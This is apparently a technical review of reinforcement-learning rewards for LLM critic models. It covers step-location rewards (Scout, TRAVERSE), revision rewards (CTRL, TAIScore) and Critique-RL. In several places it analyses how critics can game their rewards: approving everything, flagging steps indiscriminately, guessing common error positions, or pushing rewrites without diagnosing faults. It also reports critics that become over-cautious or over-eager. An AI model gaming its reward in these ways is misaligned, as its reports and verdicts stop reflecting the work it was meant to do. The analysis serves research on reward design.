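Training pushed the critic towards flagging, which is a little surprising because an all-or-nothing reward can favour approval. Suppose a critic gives a solution a 60% chance of being faulty, split evenly between three steps that each have a 20% chance of being the first error. Naming any one of them earns 0.2 on average, while approving the solution earns 0.4, so the critic does best by approving a solution it rates as probably wrong. The mix of training data may have outweighed this incentive. In PRM800K's test set, 78% of solutions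 contain an error, and if the training data is similar, a critic that leans towards flagging will earn more.

### Whether the reward needs a step label at all

Fan and colleagues got better results than DeepCritic without training on step labels. Their critic reasons about a solution, labels each step, then judges the whole solution. The reward is 1 if this final verdict is right and 0 otherwise, so the critic's own step labels don't directly affect it. Training on 3,200 solutions with this reward raised the ProcessBench average of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7, and that of the model's reasoning version from 60.3 to 85.2. *RefCritic* (2025), which rewards useful advice as well as correct verdicts, reached averages of 68 and 77 from two starting models, also without step labels.

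The likely reason is that checking the steps is the best way to reach the right verdict. Because GRPO rewards a critique as a whole, a correct verdict also reinforces the step checks that led to it. This depends on the written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the instruct model output only its labels, the F1 gain from training fell from 13.9 points to 0.7.

They also offer a mathematical argument. Let D be the true verdict, Y the true step labels, R what the model knows from reading the solution before it starts reasoning, and Z the reasoning it writes. If the critic gives the wrong verdict with probability $P_e$, then

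$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)\;-\;H_b(P_e)\;-\;H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side measures, in bits, how much the reasoning reveals about the step labels. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the critic's error rate, and $H(D\mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if all the step labels were known. Suppose half the solutions are wrong, a first reading doesn't help identify which, the step labels fully determine the verdict, and the critic errs 10% of the time. The bound is then 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

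This is weaker support than it looks, because a critic could satisfy the bound without knowing where the error is. If a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong, then knowing that the solution is wrong already provides information about the step labels, since at least one must be negative. The case for the method has to rest on the ProcessBench scores, which measure whether a critic locates the error.

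Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is also DeepCritic's starting model, with the verdict reward. Its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then declined. They think the model learned to predict that a solution was wrong without properly judging its steps. An R1-based version improved on both measures and then held steady. They recommend stopping training once verdict accuracy levels off and the critiques start getting shorter.

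A location reward therefore seems most useful for models that don't already check work step by step, because a critic must locate the error in a faulty solution to earn it. For models that already do, right-or-wrong labels may be enough, and they are far cheaper. Neither team trained the same model on the same solutions with both rewards, so nobody knows how much the step labels add.

The verdict reward works less well on agent tasks, where Fan and colleagues report gains of 2.5 to 5.4 points in first-error accuracy. They attribute the smaller gains to a looser connection between individual steps and the final outcome. This loose connection also appears in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, where the outcome of 37% of the 2,518 agent runs is the opposite of what the mistake label would suggest. The agent solved the task despite a marked mistake in 343 runs,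 and it failed in 588 runs where the annotators found no single decisive mistake.

### Why long records need partial credit

Scout judges every step of an agent's run, including those after the first mistake. Each step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response, and a run can have 200 steps. The simplest reward would be 1 if every judgment matches the human labels and 0 otherwise. A critic that judges each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would receive a reward of 1 on a 30-step run 21% of the time, on a 100-step run 0.6% of the time, and on a 200-step run about once in 28,500 attempts.

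Scout's training uses groups of four, so on 100-step runs about 98% of groups would contain no success and give GRPO nothing to learn from. The same difficulty arises outside critic training and without long records. *VeriGate* (2026) found that when models train on mathematics problems, many problems still produce only zero rewards after a full pass through the data.

Partial credit fixes this but makes it easier to earn reward without finding mistakes. In Scout's labelled data, 91% of steps are correct, so a critic that approves every step would average about 0.91 if its reward were the share of steps it judged correctly. A fairer measure is the average of $R_c$, the share of correct steps that the critic approves, and $R_i$, the share of incorrect steps that it flags. Approving everything gives $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$, for a score of 0.5. Flagging steps at random also earns 0.5 on average,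 however many the critic flags. A critic that is starting to find mistakes but also raises some false alarms may therefore score no better than one that approves everything.

Scout's reward multiplies the two shares, so that a zero in either one makes the product zero. For a run that contains a mistake, the full reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where v is 1 if the critic's verdict on the run is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verdict term matters early in training. If none of the four attempts catches a real mistake, every product is zero, but attempts that at least recognised the run as faulty still earn 0.3 and GRPO can favour them. For a run without mistakes there are no incorrect steps to catch, so the critic earns 0.7 for approving every step and 0.3 for the right verdict.

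In a run of 30 steps with three mistakes, a critic that catches two and raises three false alarms has $R_i = 2/3$ and $R_c = 24/27$. Their product is 0.593, and the reward is 0.7 × 0.593 + 0.3, or about 0.71. The table compares the three ways of scoring.

| What the critic does | All steps must match | Average of the two shares | Scout's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every step | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
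| Flags every step | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Flags one correct step and nothing else | 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Catches one mistake, no false alarms | 0 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Catches two mistakes, three false alarms | 0 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Catches all three, no false alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Approving everything earns the critic full reward on runs without mistakes, which make up 55% of the labelled data. But on a faulty run, it always earns the lowest reward in its group, so training pushes the critic away from approving such runs.

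The third row gives the critic little reason to flag steps at random, because the run may be clean. If the critic assigns probability p to a run being faulty and can't find the mistake, flagging an arbitrary step earns about 0.3p on average, while approving the run earns 1 − p. Flagging is better only when p is above about 77%.

A more serious weakness is that the reward gives the first mistake no special weight, although the system's purpose is to find it. Suppose the critic catches all three mistakes but also flags one sound step before the first one. It earns a reward of 0.97 even though it misidentifies where the run first went wrong. If it misses the first mistake but catches the other two without false alarms, it still earns 0.77.

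Mistakes also cluster. In the terminal runs, a step is wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. A critic can therefore raise $R_i$ just by continuing to flag steps after the first one it suspects. The Scout paper gives reasons for using the product but doesn't report results from training with the alternatives.

Another approach still asks for a single step number but gives credit for near misses. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8B critic to name the agent and the step responsible when a team of AI agents fails. Its reward shrinks as the named step gets further from the labelled one. The critic beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18% on Who&When, a set of 127 hand-labelled failures. Unlike Scout's, this reward focuses on the decisive step, but a critic can also earn it by guessing where mistakes usually occur. If half of all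 first mistakes come within the first few steps, a critic that always names an early step will often be close.

### TRAVERSE and the frontier judges

The Scout paper also introduces TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 agent runs with human labels for the first mistake. It contains 721 runs in a computer terminal, 102 of biological data analysis, and 600 of software engineering, in which agents fix reported problems in real code. Software and terminal runs average about 33 steps. The median first mistake comes at step 14 in software runs and step 7 in terminal runs. An earlier benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), had 148 annotated records, and the best model of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on it.

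The researchers showed each full run to six large general models and asked for the number of the step with the first mistake. The table shows how often the models named the correct step, and how often they came within three steps of it, on runs that contain a mistake.

| Judge | Software: exact | Software: within 3 | Terminal: exact | Terminal: within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
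| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

Every judge found the exact step in fewer than a third of the runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did as well as much larger models on terminal work. The human annotators didn't always choose the same step, which explains some of the misses. But their disagreement can't easily explain why the best judges were off by more than three steps, or reported no mistake, in about half the runs.

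Claude Opus 4.6 did so badly on software partly because it flagged only 32% of the faulty runs. It named the right step in 23% of the runs it flagged. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% and named the right step in 27% of those. The two models differ much more in how often they flag a faulty run than in how often they find the mistake in the runs they flag.

The paper concludes that judging whether a run contains a mistake is far easier than locating it. The highest scores for detecting a mistake are 69.9 on software runs and 88.2 on terminal runs, using the usual F1 rather than ProcessBench's version. But a judge that called every run faulty would score 67.5 and 85.7, because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the terminal runs are faulty. Five of the six judges score below that baseline on software, and the best terminal score is only 2.5 points above it.

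GPT-5.5's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 80% of the terminal runs that had no mistake. The higher scores on terminal runs therefore come largely from the larger share of faulty runs in that part of the benchmark. These judges are poor at both tasks. Reports of a location score should always include the share of runs without a mistake that the judge flags.

### What Scout achieves

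The Scout paper states that its small critic locates first mistakes more accurately than the frontier judges. It describes a suitable test on 258 held-out runs, comparing a version of Scout trained only with the warm start to one that also had reinforcement learning. But the paper reports no location score for either version. The draft is also missing a figure on how accuracy changes with run length, with only a placeholder in its place. Until the scores appear, nobody outside the team can check the claim or tell whether the reward improved on supervised fine-tuning.

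The paper does give results for best-of-N selection. An agent attempts a task several times, Scout reads each attempt, and the researchers keep the one it rates most likely to be correct. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scout chooses | 90.2 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9 | 77.4 |
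| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one attempt | 67.4 | 76.8 |

Scout comes first on both benchmarks, which is impressive for such a small model, but its margins are small in absolute terms. It leads Gemini 3 Flash by three of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The 90.2% figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 needs an explanation because it corresponds to 80.3 tasks, which is not a whole number. It could be an average over repeated selections or a mistake.

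Scout's familiarity with the tasks may account for part of its lead. It trained on runs from TerminalBench and from several versions of SWE-bench, including Verified. The researchers kept the 258 runs of their location test separate from the training data, but they don't describe doing the same for the selection experiment. If Scout had trained on labelled attempts at the same tasks, it would have had an advantage over the Gemini models in recognising a good attempt. The paper also reports a gain from 50.1% to 53.2% on science tasks, a field excluded from Scout's training.

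Best-of-N selection uses only Scout's overall confidence in each attempt, so it doesn't test whether Scout can locate faulty steps. A critic that ranked attempts equally well without finding any faulty steps would get the same result.

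## Rewarding the critic when its advice leads to a correct revision

A location reward needs a label for the faulty step and gives no credit for advice on how to fix it. A revision reward instead gives the critic credit if the actor's revised answer is correct. Xie and colleagues' code critic, CTRL, is the clearest example because unit tests can score every revision automatically.

### How CTRL trains its critic

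The actor is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. The critic starts as a copy of the same model and is first trained, in the warm start, on critiques written with the help of test results. For each training problem, the actor writes four programs, and the critic writes eight critiques of each. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. The critic is instructed in its prompt not to give a solution, which limits answer leakage, although a detailed suggestion can come close to giving one.

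The actor then reads the problem, its own program and one critique, and writes a new program. The critique gets a reward of 1 if the new program passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares the eight rewards and updates the critic, while the actor stays fixed.

Let x be the problem, y₀ the first program, c a critique and y the revised program. R(y) is 1 if y passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The critic writes c with probability $Q_\theta(c\mid x,y_0)$, and the actor responds with y with probability $\pi(y\mid x,y_0,c)$. Training maximises

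$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y_0}\Big[\sum_c Q_\theta(c\mid x,y_0)\,h(c)\Big],\qquad h(c)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x,y_0,c)\,R(y)$$

Here h(c) is the chance that the actor produces a correct program after reading critique c. The objective is the average of h(c) over critiques sampled from the critic.

The only outside information in the objective is R, which comes from the tests. No term compares the critique with a reference critique or a labelled error. The parameters θ appear only in the critic's probabilities, so the team can estimate the gradient by sampling critiques and revisions and scoring the revisions. This doesn't require access to the actor's parameters, so the actor could be a commercial model that only returns text.

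### Why the reward is noisy

The critic's reward depends on the outcome of one revision, which may succeed or fail by luck, rather than on h(c) itself. Suppose one critique gives the actor a 60% chance of success and another gives it 40%. With one revision each, the better critique scores higher 36% of the time, lower 16% of the time, and the same 48% of the time.

Xie and colleagues describe the variance as growing with the number of possible critiques and programs. A standard identity shows more exactly where the noise comes from:

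$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}\big(h(c)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[h(c)\,(1-h(c))\big]$$

The first term is the variation in reward due to differences between critiques, which the critic should learn from. The second is the variation due to chance in the actor's revisions. If half the critiques have a 60% chance of leading to a correct revision and half have a 40% chance, the terms are 0.01 and 0.24, so only 4% of the variation in reward reflects the quality of the critique.

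Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, which trains a second network to predict the final reward from the critique written so far. The predictions were unstable. The researchers think this is because a critique's value depends on whether the whole is accurate, complete and constructive, which makes it hard to attribute the reward to particular words.

GRPO avoids having to predict the expected reward, and it compares critiques of the same program, which removes differences in difficulty between programs. If the actor fixes one program nine times in ten whatever the critic writes, and another only one time in ten, the raw rewards mostly reflect which program the critic received. The comparison doesn't remove the randomness in the actor's output, because each critique still gets only one revision.

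Because GRPO subtracts the group average, one apparent refinement of the reward is also redundant. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic for detecting sarcasm with a reward of +1 if its feedback turns a wrong answer right, −1 if it turns a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. CTRL's reward gives 1 whenever the revised program is correct, even if the first version was too. But all the critiques in a group respond to the same first answer, so on a yes-or-no question the two rewards differ only by a constant within each group, which the subtraction removes.

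Sampling more revisions per critique reduces the noise. In the example above, five revisions would raise the useful share of the variation from 4% to about 17%. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the actor wrote five revisions for each critique. A large judge model compared each revision with the original answer, and the critique's reward was the average result, with half credit for ties. Using fewer revisions or fewer critiques made the trained critics slightly but consistently worse.

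The same experiment gives a reason to accept a noisy reward. The team trained a second critic on the judge model's preferences between critiques, without using any revisions. Human raters preferred this critic's critiques to those of the other comparison models, but the critiques led to revisions of about the same quality. The raters said they analysed errors thoroughly but made vague suggestions. A reward based on revisions penalises vague suggestions, which a reader judging the critique alone may not notice.

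### Revising more than once

An actor can revise its solution repeatedly. Xie and colleagues model this as a chain with two states, right and wrong. Let k be the chance that a revision keeps a right answer right, and r the chance that it repairs a wrong one. (Here r is a share of the wrong solutions only, unlike the wrong-to-right rate, which counts all solutions.) If a share $a_t$ of solutions is right after t rounds, then

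$$a_{t+1}=k\,a_t+r\,(1-a_t)$$

Their strong critic starts with 10% of solutions right, keeps 90% of right answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones. The first three rounds are

- round 1: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36
- round 2: 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.516
- round 3: 0.9 × 0.516 + 0.3 × 0.484 ≈ 0.61

The share stops rising when as many solutions break as get repaired. Setting $a_{t+1}=a_t$ gives the long-run level:

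$$a_\infty=\frac{r}{(1-k)+r}=\frac{0.3}{0.1+0.3}=0.75$$

Each round multiplies the distance to 0.75 by k − r, or 0.6. With a weaker critic that keeps 70% of correct answers and repairs 15% of wrong ones, the share of correct answers levels off at one third. If the actor ignores its earlier answer and tries again, k and r both equal its ordinary success rate of 10%, so the share stays at 10%.

The long-run accuracy doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. It depends only on the ratio of the repair rate to the breakage rate, so halving breakage from 10% to 5% raises it to 0.857, as doubling the repair rate would. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the general formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They used rates measured in a single round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions fit well for eight models that revised their own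 answers without a separate critic.

### What CTRL achieves with its own actor

Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests, always using Qwen2.5-Coder as the actor. The table gives percentages of all problems, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the critique | Solved | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
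| CTRL, warm start only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, five rounds | 12.48 | 7.03 | 2.42 |
| CTRL, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 3.4 points over the warm start, and nearly two thirds of that gain came from breaking fewer working programs. GPT-4o's advice repaired slightly more programs than CTRL's but broke more than twice as many, so CTRL scored higher as a critic. CTRL reached 11.76%, the same as the untrained model when it could see the test results, although CTRL's critic never runs the code.

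Better verdicts from the critic explain little of this, at least as measured by their average F1, which rose only from 68.6 after the warm start to 69.1. The critic may have shifted towards approving more programs, or its advice may have become less likely to ruin a program that it wrongly flagged. A revision reward doesn't guarantee such restraint, since Xi and colleagues found that critics trained only on the results of revision became either too cautious or too eager to demand changes.

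The chain overestimates what repeated revision achieves here. In the first round, CTRL's actor kept about 89% of its right programs and repaired about 5% of its wrong ones. If those rates held, it would solve 22% of the problems after five rounds, but it solved 16.24%. Most likely, the first rounds fix the easy cases, so the repair rate falls. The procedure also ends when the critic judges a program correct, so a wrong program it approves is not revised again.

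The gains are much smaller on the other two benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, one round raised the share solved from 30.5% to 33.2%, and four more rounds added almost nothing. On MBPP+, a set of basic tasks, the share rose from 77.8% to 78.8%. The same critic gave smaller gains on CodeContests when GPT-4o was the actor.

### Better diagnosis or a fresh start

The critic receives a reward for any text that helps this particular actor, whether or not the text names the fault. Two measurements by Xie and colleagues suggest that this is a practical concern. After standardising variable names, they scored each revised program's similarity to the original from 0 to 1. The average was 0.482 when the untrained model criticised its own work and 0.313 with CTRL, so CTRL's critiques led to much heavier rewriting. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of programs also timed out after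 CTRL's critiques, compared with 10.54% of first attempts and 8.93% after GPT-4o's critiques.

Xie and colleagues interpret the heavier rewriting as a sign of better diagnosis. Small edits can't fix a program built on the wrong algorithm, so a critic that recognises this problem should recommend large ones. The researchers attribute the timeouts to more comprehensive programs that take longer to run. Alternatively, the critic may have learned that the actor does better when it abandons its first attempt, and much of the critique's content may be incidental. The warm start could have taught the critic to recommend this, since its example critiques called for starting over whenever a program failed every test.

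One of the paper's sample critiques fits both readings. The problem is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k 0s or at most k 1s. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two numbers, so it counts a substring twice if it meets both. For the string 01 with k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3.

The critique mentions that the program mishandles this overlap. But it also wrongly claims that the program fails to consider every substring, and it recommends replacing the whole method with nested loops that check each one. Subtracting the substrings counted twice would have been enough. The recommended version should give the right answer, but it is far slower on long strings, which suggests one way CTRL's advice could cause timeouts.

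Small code models can solve more problems by starting afresh than by revising a failed program. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave models up to eight retries after a failed program on MBPP+. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of the tasks when it received only the original problem again and 68.8% when it also saw its failed program. Adding the test output made no difference. Models that saw their failed program tended to copy it, and between 33% and 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they started from the problem alone. Telling them to diagnose the failure before rewriting cut the copying by about a third.

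İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found that accurate feedback matters when a model is shown the failed program. The experiment used 290 cases in which small models had failed eight times. Showing the failed program alone led to 8 solutions, adding generic remarks led to 11, and adding facts from the tests led to 26. Starting over without the program also led to 26, so the accurate feedback only made up for the harm of showing the failed program.

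Larger models may behave differently. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repairing a program with error messages did at least as well as drawing new samples for every model except one with eight billion parameters, although the two methods used different sampling settings, so the comparison isn't clean. CTRL's actor has 32 billion parameters, which favours the diagnosis reading. But in Verma's experiments, the harm from seeing a failed program depended mainly on how often the model's first attempts succeeded. The harm was 1.9 points for a model that solved 70.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 13.8 points for one that solved 20.1%. CTRL's actor solves under 8% of CodeContests problems on the first attempt, well below that range.

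A rough calculation is also consistent with the fresh-start reading. If all the problems were equally hard, a second independent attempt at every failed one would solve another 7.3% of the total, more than the 4.73% that CTRL's advice repaired. The real figure must be lower because the problems the actor fails are harder. Xie and colleagues report no comparison with a fixed message such as "this program is wrong, start again", sent only when the critic gives a negative verdict. That comparison would show how much the analysis and suggestions contribute beyond the verdict.

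The difference may not matter to someone who only wants a working program, but it matters a great deal to someone who reads the critique to find the fault or has to review the changes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) shows that unit tests reveal little about it. The benchmark plants known errors in working programs and asks models to fix them with as few edits as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the unit tests about equally often (76.1% and 75.7%), so a reward based on those tests would score them about the same. But their edit precision, roughly the share of their edits that the repair needed, was 39.7% and 71.8%.

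### Paying only for the weakness the critique named

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) designed a revision reward called TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score) to try to close this gap. It applies to creative writing and research reports, where no test can decide whether a revision is correct, so a large language model acts as the judge.

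The judge reads the task, the first response, the critique and the revision together. It first gives four scores from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and actionable
- whether the revision follows it
- whether the revision improves on the issue that the critique raised
- whether both stay faithful to the task

It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. It is instructed to give a low score if the response improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. A critique that just says to start over should therefore score low even when the new response is better. The critic writes four critiques of each response, and GRPO compares their scores.

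Kim and colleagues trained three critics from Qwen3-8B with different rewards, and used the same model as the actor. They then measured how much one revision raised the actor's WritingBench score from its initial 72.33. The lower half of the table shows tests of whether the content of the critique matters.

| Feedback given to the actor | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Critic rewarded only for a better revision | +2.11 |
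| Critic rewarded only for the quality of the critique | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 |
| No critique, only a request to improve | +0.97 |
| The same generic critique for every response | +1.01 |
| TAIScore critique written for a different response | +0.55 |

A second attempt without useful feedback accounts for about a third of the gain. The rest depends on giving the actor the critique written for its own response, and a critique meant for another response is worse than none. CTRL lacks this kind of control. Kim and colleagues ran theirs only on the TAIScore critic, however, so nobody knows whether the critic rewarded for better revisions wrote less specific advice or just less effective advice.

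TAIScore's finer scale, rather than targeting, could also explain the 0.67-point advantage over that critic. Its reward had only three values, for a worse, equal or better revision, while TAIScore had ten. A finer scale produces fewer ties, so fewer groups give GRPO no signal.

TAIScore still depends on the actor, as Kim and colleagues intend. They had critics of two sizes comment on the same story, which the eight-billion-parameter actor then revised. A judge rated the larger critic's comments higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but rated the actor's success in following them at only 3.50, against 8.75 for the smaller critic's. The larger critic had asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives and the ending, and the actor adopted only isolated pieces. The smaller critic had asked for changes the actor could make, such as adding a rival. A revision reward therefore favours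 criticism that the current actor can use over more penetrating criticism. So that the critic would keep up with the actor, Kim and colleagues alternated between training the critic and training the actor on its improved responses, which brought a further gain.

The method also relies on the judge to determine why a response improved. As a check, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 examples. The two judges' top choices overlapped for 89.5% of the tasks, and they agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that both ranked. This makes it less likely that the reward reflects one model's quirks, but both judges could still overrate critiques that sound plausible. For code, tests could still determine whether the revision works, so the judge would only need to assess whether the critique identified what was wrong.

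## Combining the reward for judging with the reward for helping

A revision reward trains the critic's verdict only indirectly, through what the actor does after reading the critique. Xi and colleagues found that this wasn't enough to teach a critic to judge solutions, so their system, Critique-RL, also rewards correct verdicts directly. *RefCritic* combines the same two rewards differently.

### Three revision rewards and two kinds of failure

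Xi and colleagues ran their diagnostic experiment on GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-3B as the starting model for both actor and critic. They trained the actor to solve problems and follow critiques, then left it unchanged. After a warm start, they trained the critic separately with each of three rewards. All three depend only on whether the actor's first answer and revised answer are correct.

| First answer → revised answer | Plain reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
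|---|---|---|---|
| right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain and improvement rewards produced over-cautious critics. The actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected few additional wrong answers because the critic mostly encouraged it to keep its answer. The correction reward produced an over-eager critic, whose advice led the actor to correct more wrong answers but still risked making right ones wrong.

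The researchers traced both failures to the verdicts. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of solution, right or wrong, but worsened them on the other. The effect on the final answers was modest, with accuracy after revision staying between about 77% and 80% in all the training curves. The paper doesn't mention repeated runs. Verdict accuracy on wrong solutions varies much more, from about 55% to 70%.

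### Why two of the rewards are equivalent

Let $R_0$ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $R_1$ be the same for the revised answer. The plain reward is $R_1$, and the improvement reward is $R_1 - R_0$. Xu and colleagues use the improvement reward for the feedback of ProCrit, their sarcasm critic. For any given first answer, the two rewards differ only by the constant $R_0$, which GRPO removes. They are also equivalent on average under other policy-gradient methods, which isn't mentioned in the Critique-RL paper.

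Subtracting $R_0$ doesn't change the average direction of training. A policy-gradient method updates the critic's parameters φ by the average of $r\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)$, where r is the reward and $\pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)$ is the probability of writing critique c for problem x and solution y. For any number b that depends only on x and y,

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[b\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)\big]=b\,\nabla_\phi\sum_c \pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)=b\,\nabla_\phi 1=0$$

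A number subtracted in this way is called a baseline, and it affects only how noisy the updates are. Suppose 70 of 100 first answers are right, and the critiques lead to ten repairs and two spoiled answers. The plain reward equals 1 for 78 answers, 68 of which were already right. The improvement reward is nonzero only for the 12 answers that went from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so its updates are less noisy. But both rewards push the critic the same way on average, so it makes sense that both produced cautious critics.

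The correction reward is different because it multiplies the plain reward by 1 when the first answer is wrong and by 0.2 when it is right. Wrong first answers therefore count five times as heavily. Whether this matters depends on the training algorithm. Xi and colleagues describe the diagnostic runs only as policy gradient, but they train Critique-RL itself with REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO. As inclusionAI's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* explains, this method compares each reward with the average of the others in its group:

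$$A_i = r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j$$

Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of a right solution, and the answer stays right after three of them and becomes wrong after the fourth. The advantages are

| Algorithm and critique | Plain | Improvement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, answer stays right | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
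| RLOO, answer becomes wrong | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| GRPO, answer stays right | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GRPO, answer becomes wrong | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

With GRPO, all three rewards would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 0.2. Kim and colleagues rely on this property when they compare rewards with different scales. The diagnostic runs produced two similar critics and a third that differed, which is consistent with RLOO or another method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

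This argument assumes that each group contains critiques of a single solution. The weights can matter under GRPO if a group mixes different first answers, as in *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains the answering model itself to handle criticism. The reward is 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. In the paper's experiments, rewarding only the final answer improved little on the first answer, while rewards that distinguish the four cases improved on it more.

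### Why a poor judge becomes cautious or eager

A simple calculation may explain why the correction reward pushed the critic the other way. Suppose the actor leaves approved solutions unchanged. Of the solutions the critic flags, the actor corrects 40% of the wrong ones and spoils 40% of the right ones. Let p be the critic's probability that a solution is wrong.

If p is the probability that the solution is wrong, flagging it under the plain reward gains 0.4p on average from repairs and loses 0.4(1 − p) from spoiled answers, so flagging raises the expected reward only if p is above 50%. Under the correction reward, a spoiled answer lowers the reward by 0.2 instead of 1. The expected loss falls to 0.08(1 − p), so flagging raises the expected reward whenever p is above about 17%.

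The 3B actor gets 34% of GSM8K's test problems wrong on its own. A critic that couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones would assign every solution a 34% chance of being wrong. It would earn the most reward by approving everything under the plain reward and flagging everything under the correction reward. These strategies are extreme versions of the two failures in the experiment.

Changing the reward weights moves the cutoff but doesn't help the critic tell right solutions from wrong ones. If the critic could assign a probability of error near 100% to wrong solutions and near 0% to right ones, the cutoff would hardly matter.

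Unlike a verdict reward, the revision reward also gives a weak and noisy signal for learning this skill. In the example, a correct verdict raises the expected reward by only 0.4, and luck in the actor's revision obscures much of that difference.

### Critique-RL's two stages

Critique-RL begins with the verdict reward alone. The critic judges each step of a solution and then the final answer, and it earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the answer matches the answer key. The actor doesn't need to write revisions at this stage, so training takes less compute.

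The second stage adds the revision reward. With V equal to 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_1+\beta_1 V-\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{I}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{II}})\big]$$

The last term is a penalty that grows as the critic's word probabilities, $\pi_{\text{II}}$, move away from those of the critic at the end of stage one, $\pi_{\text{I}}$. The verdict reward and the penalty both discourage the critic from becoming less accurate in its verdicts to get more reward from revisions. The paper's main text sets $\beta_1$ to 0.2, so a correct verdict adds a fifth as much reward as a correct revision, but an appendix gives the chosen value as 0.9.

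Each stage lasts 500 training steps. For the 3B critic on MATH, stage one raised verdict accuracy from 66.5% to 78.7%, but the share of problems solved after revision rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. Stage two raised that share to 48.6% and verdict accuracy to 82.8%. The critic evidently needed training in giving advice as well as in judging. In one of the paper's examples, the stage-one critic finds an error but gives poor advice, and the actor's revision is still wrong. The stage-two critic finds the same error and gives advice that leads to the right answer.

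Running both stages a second time raised the figures further, to 51.0% solved and 86.5% verdict accuracy.

### Results on mathematics

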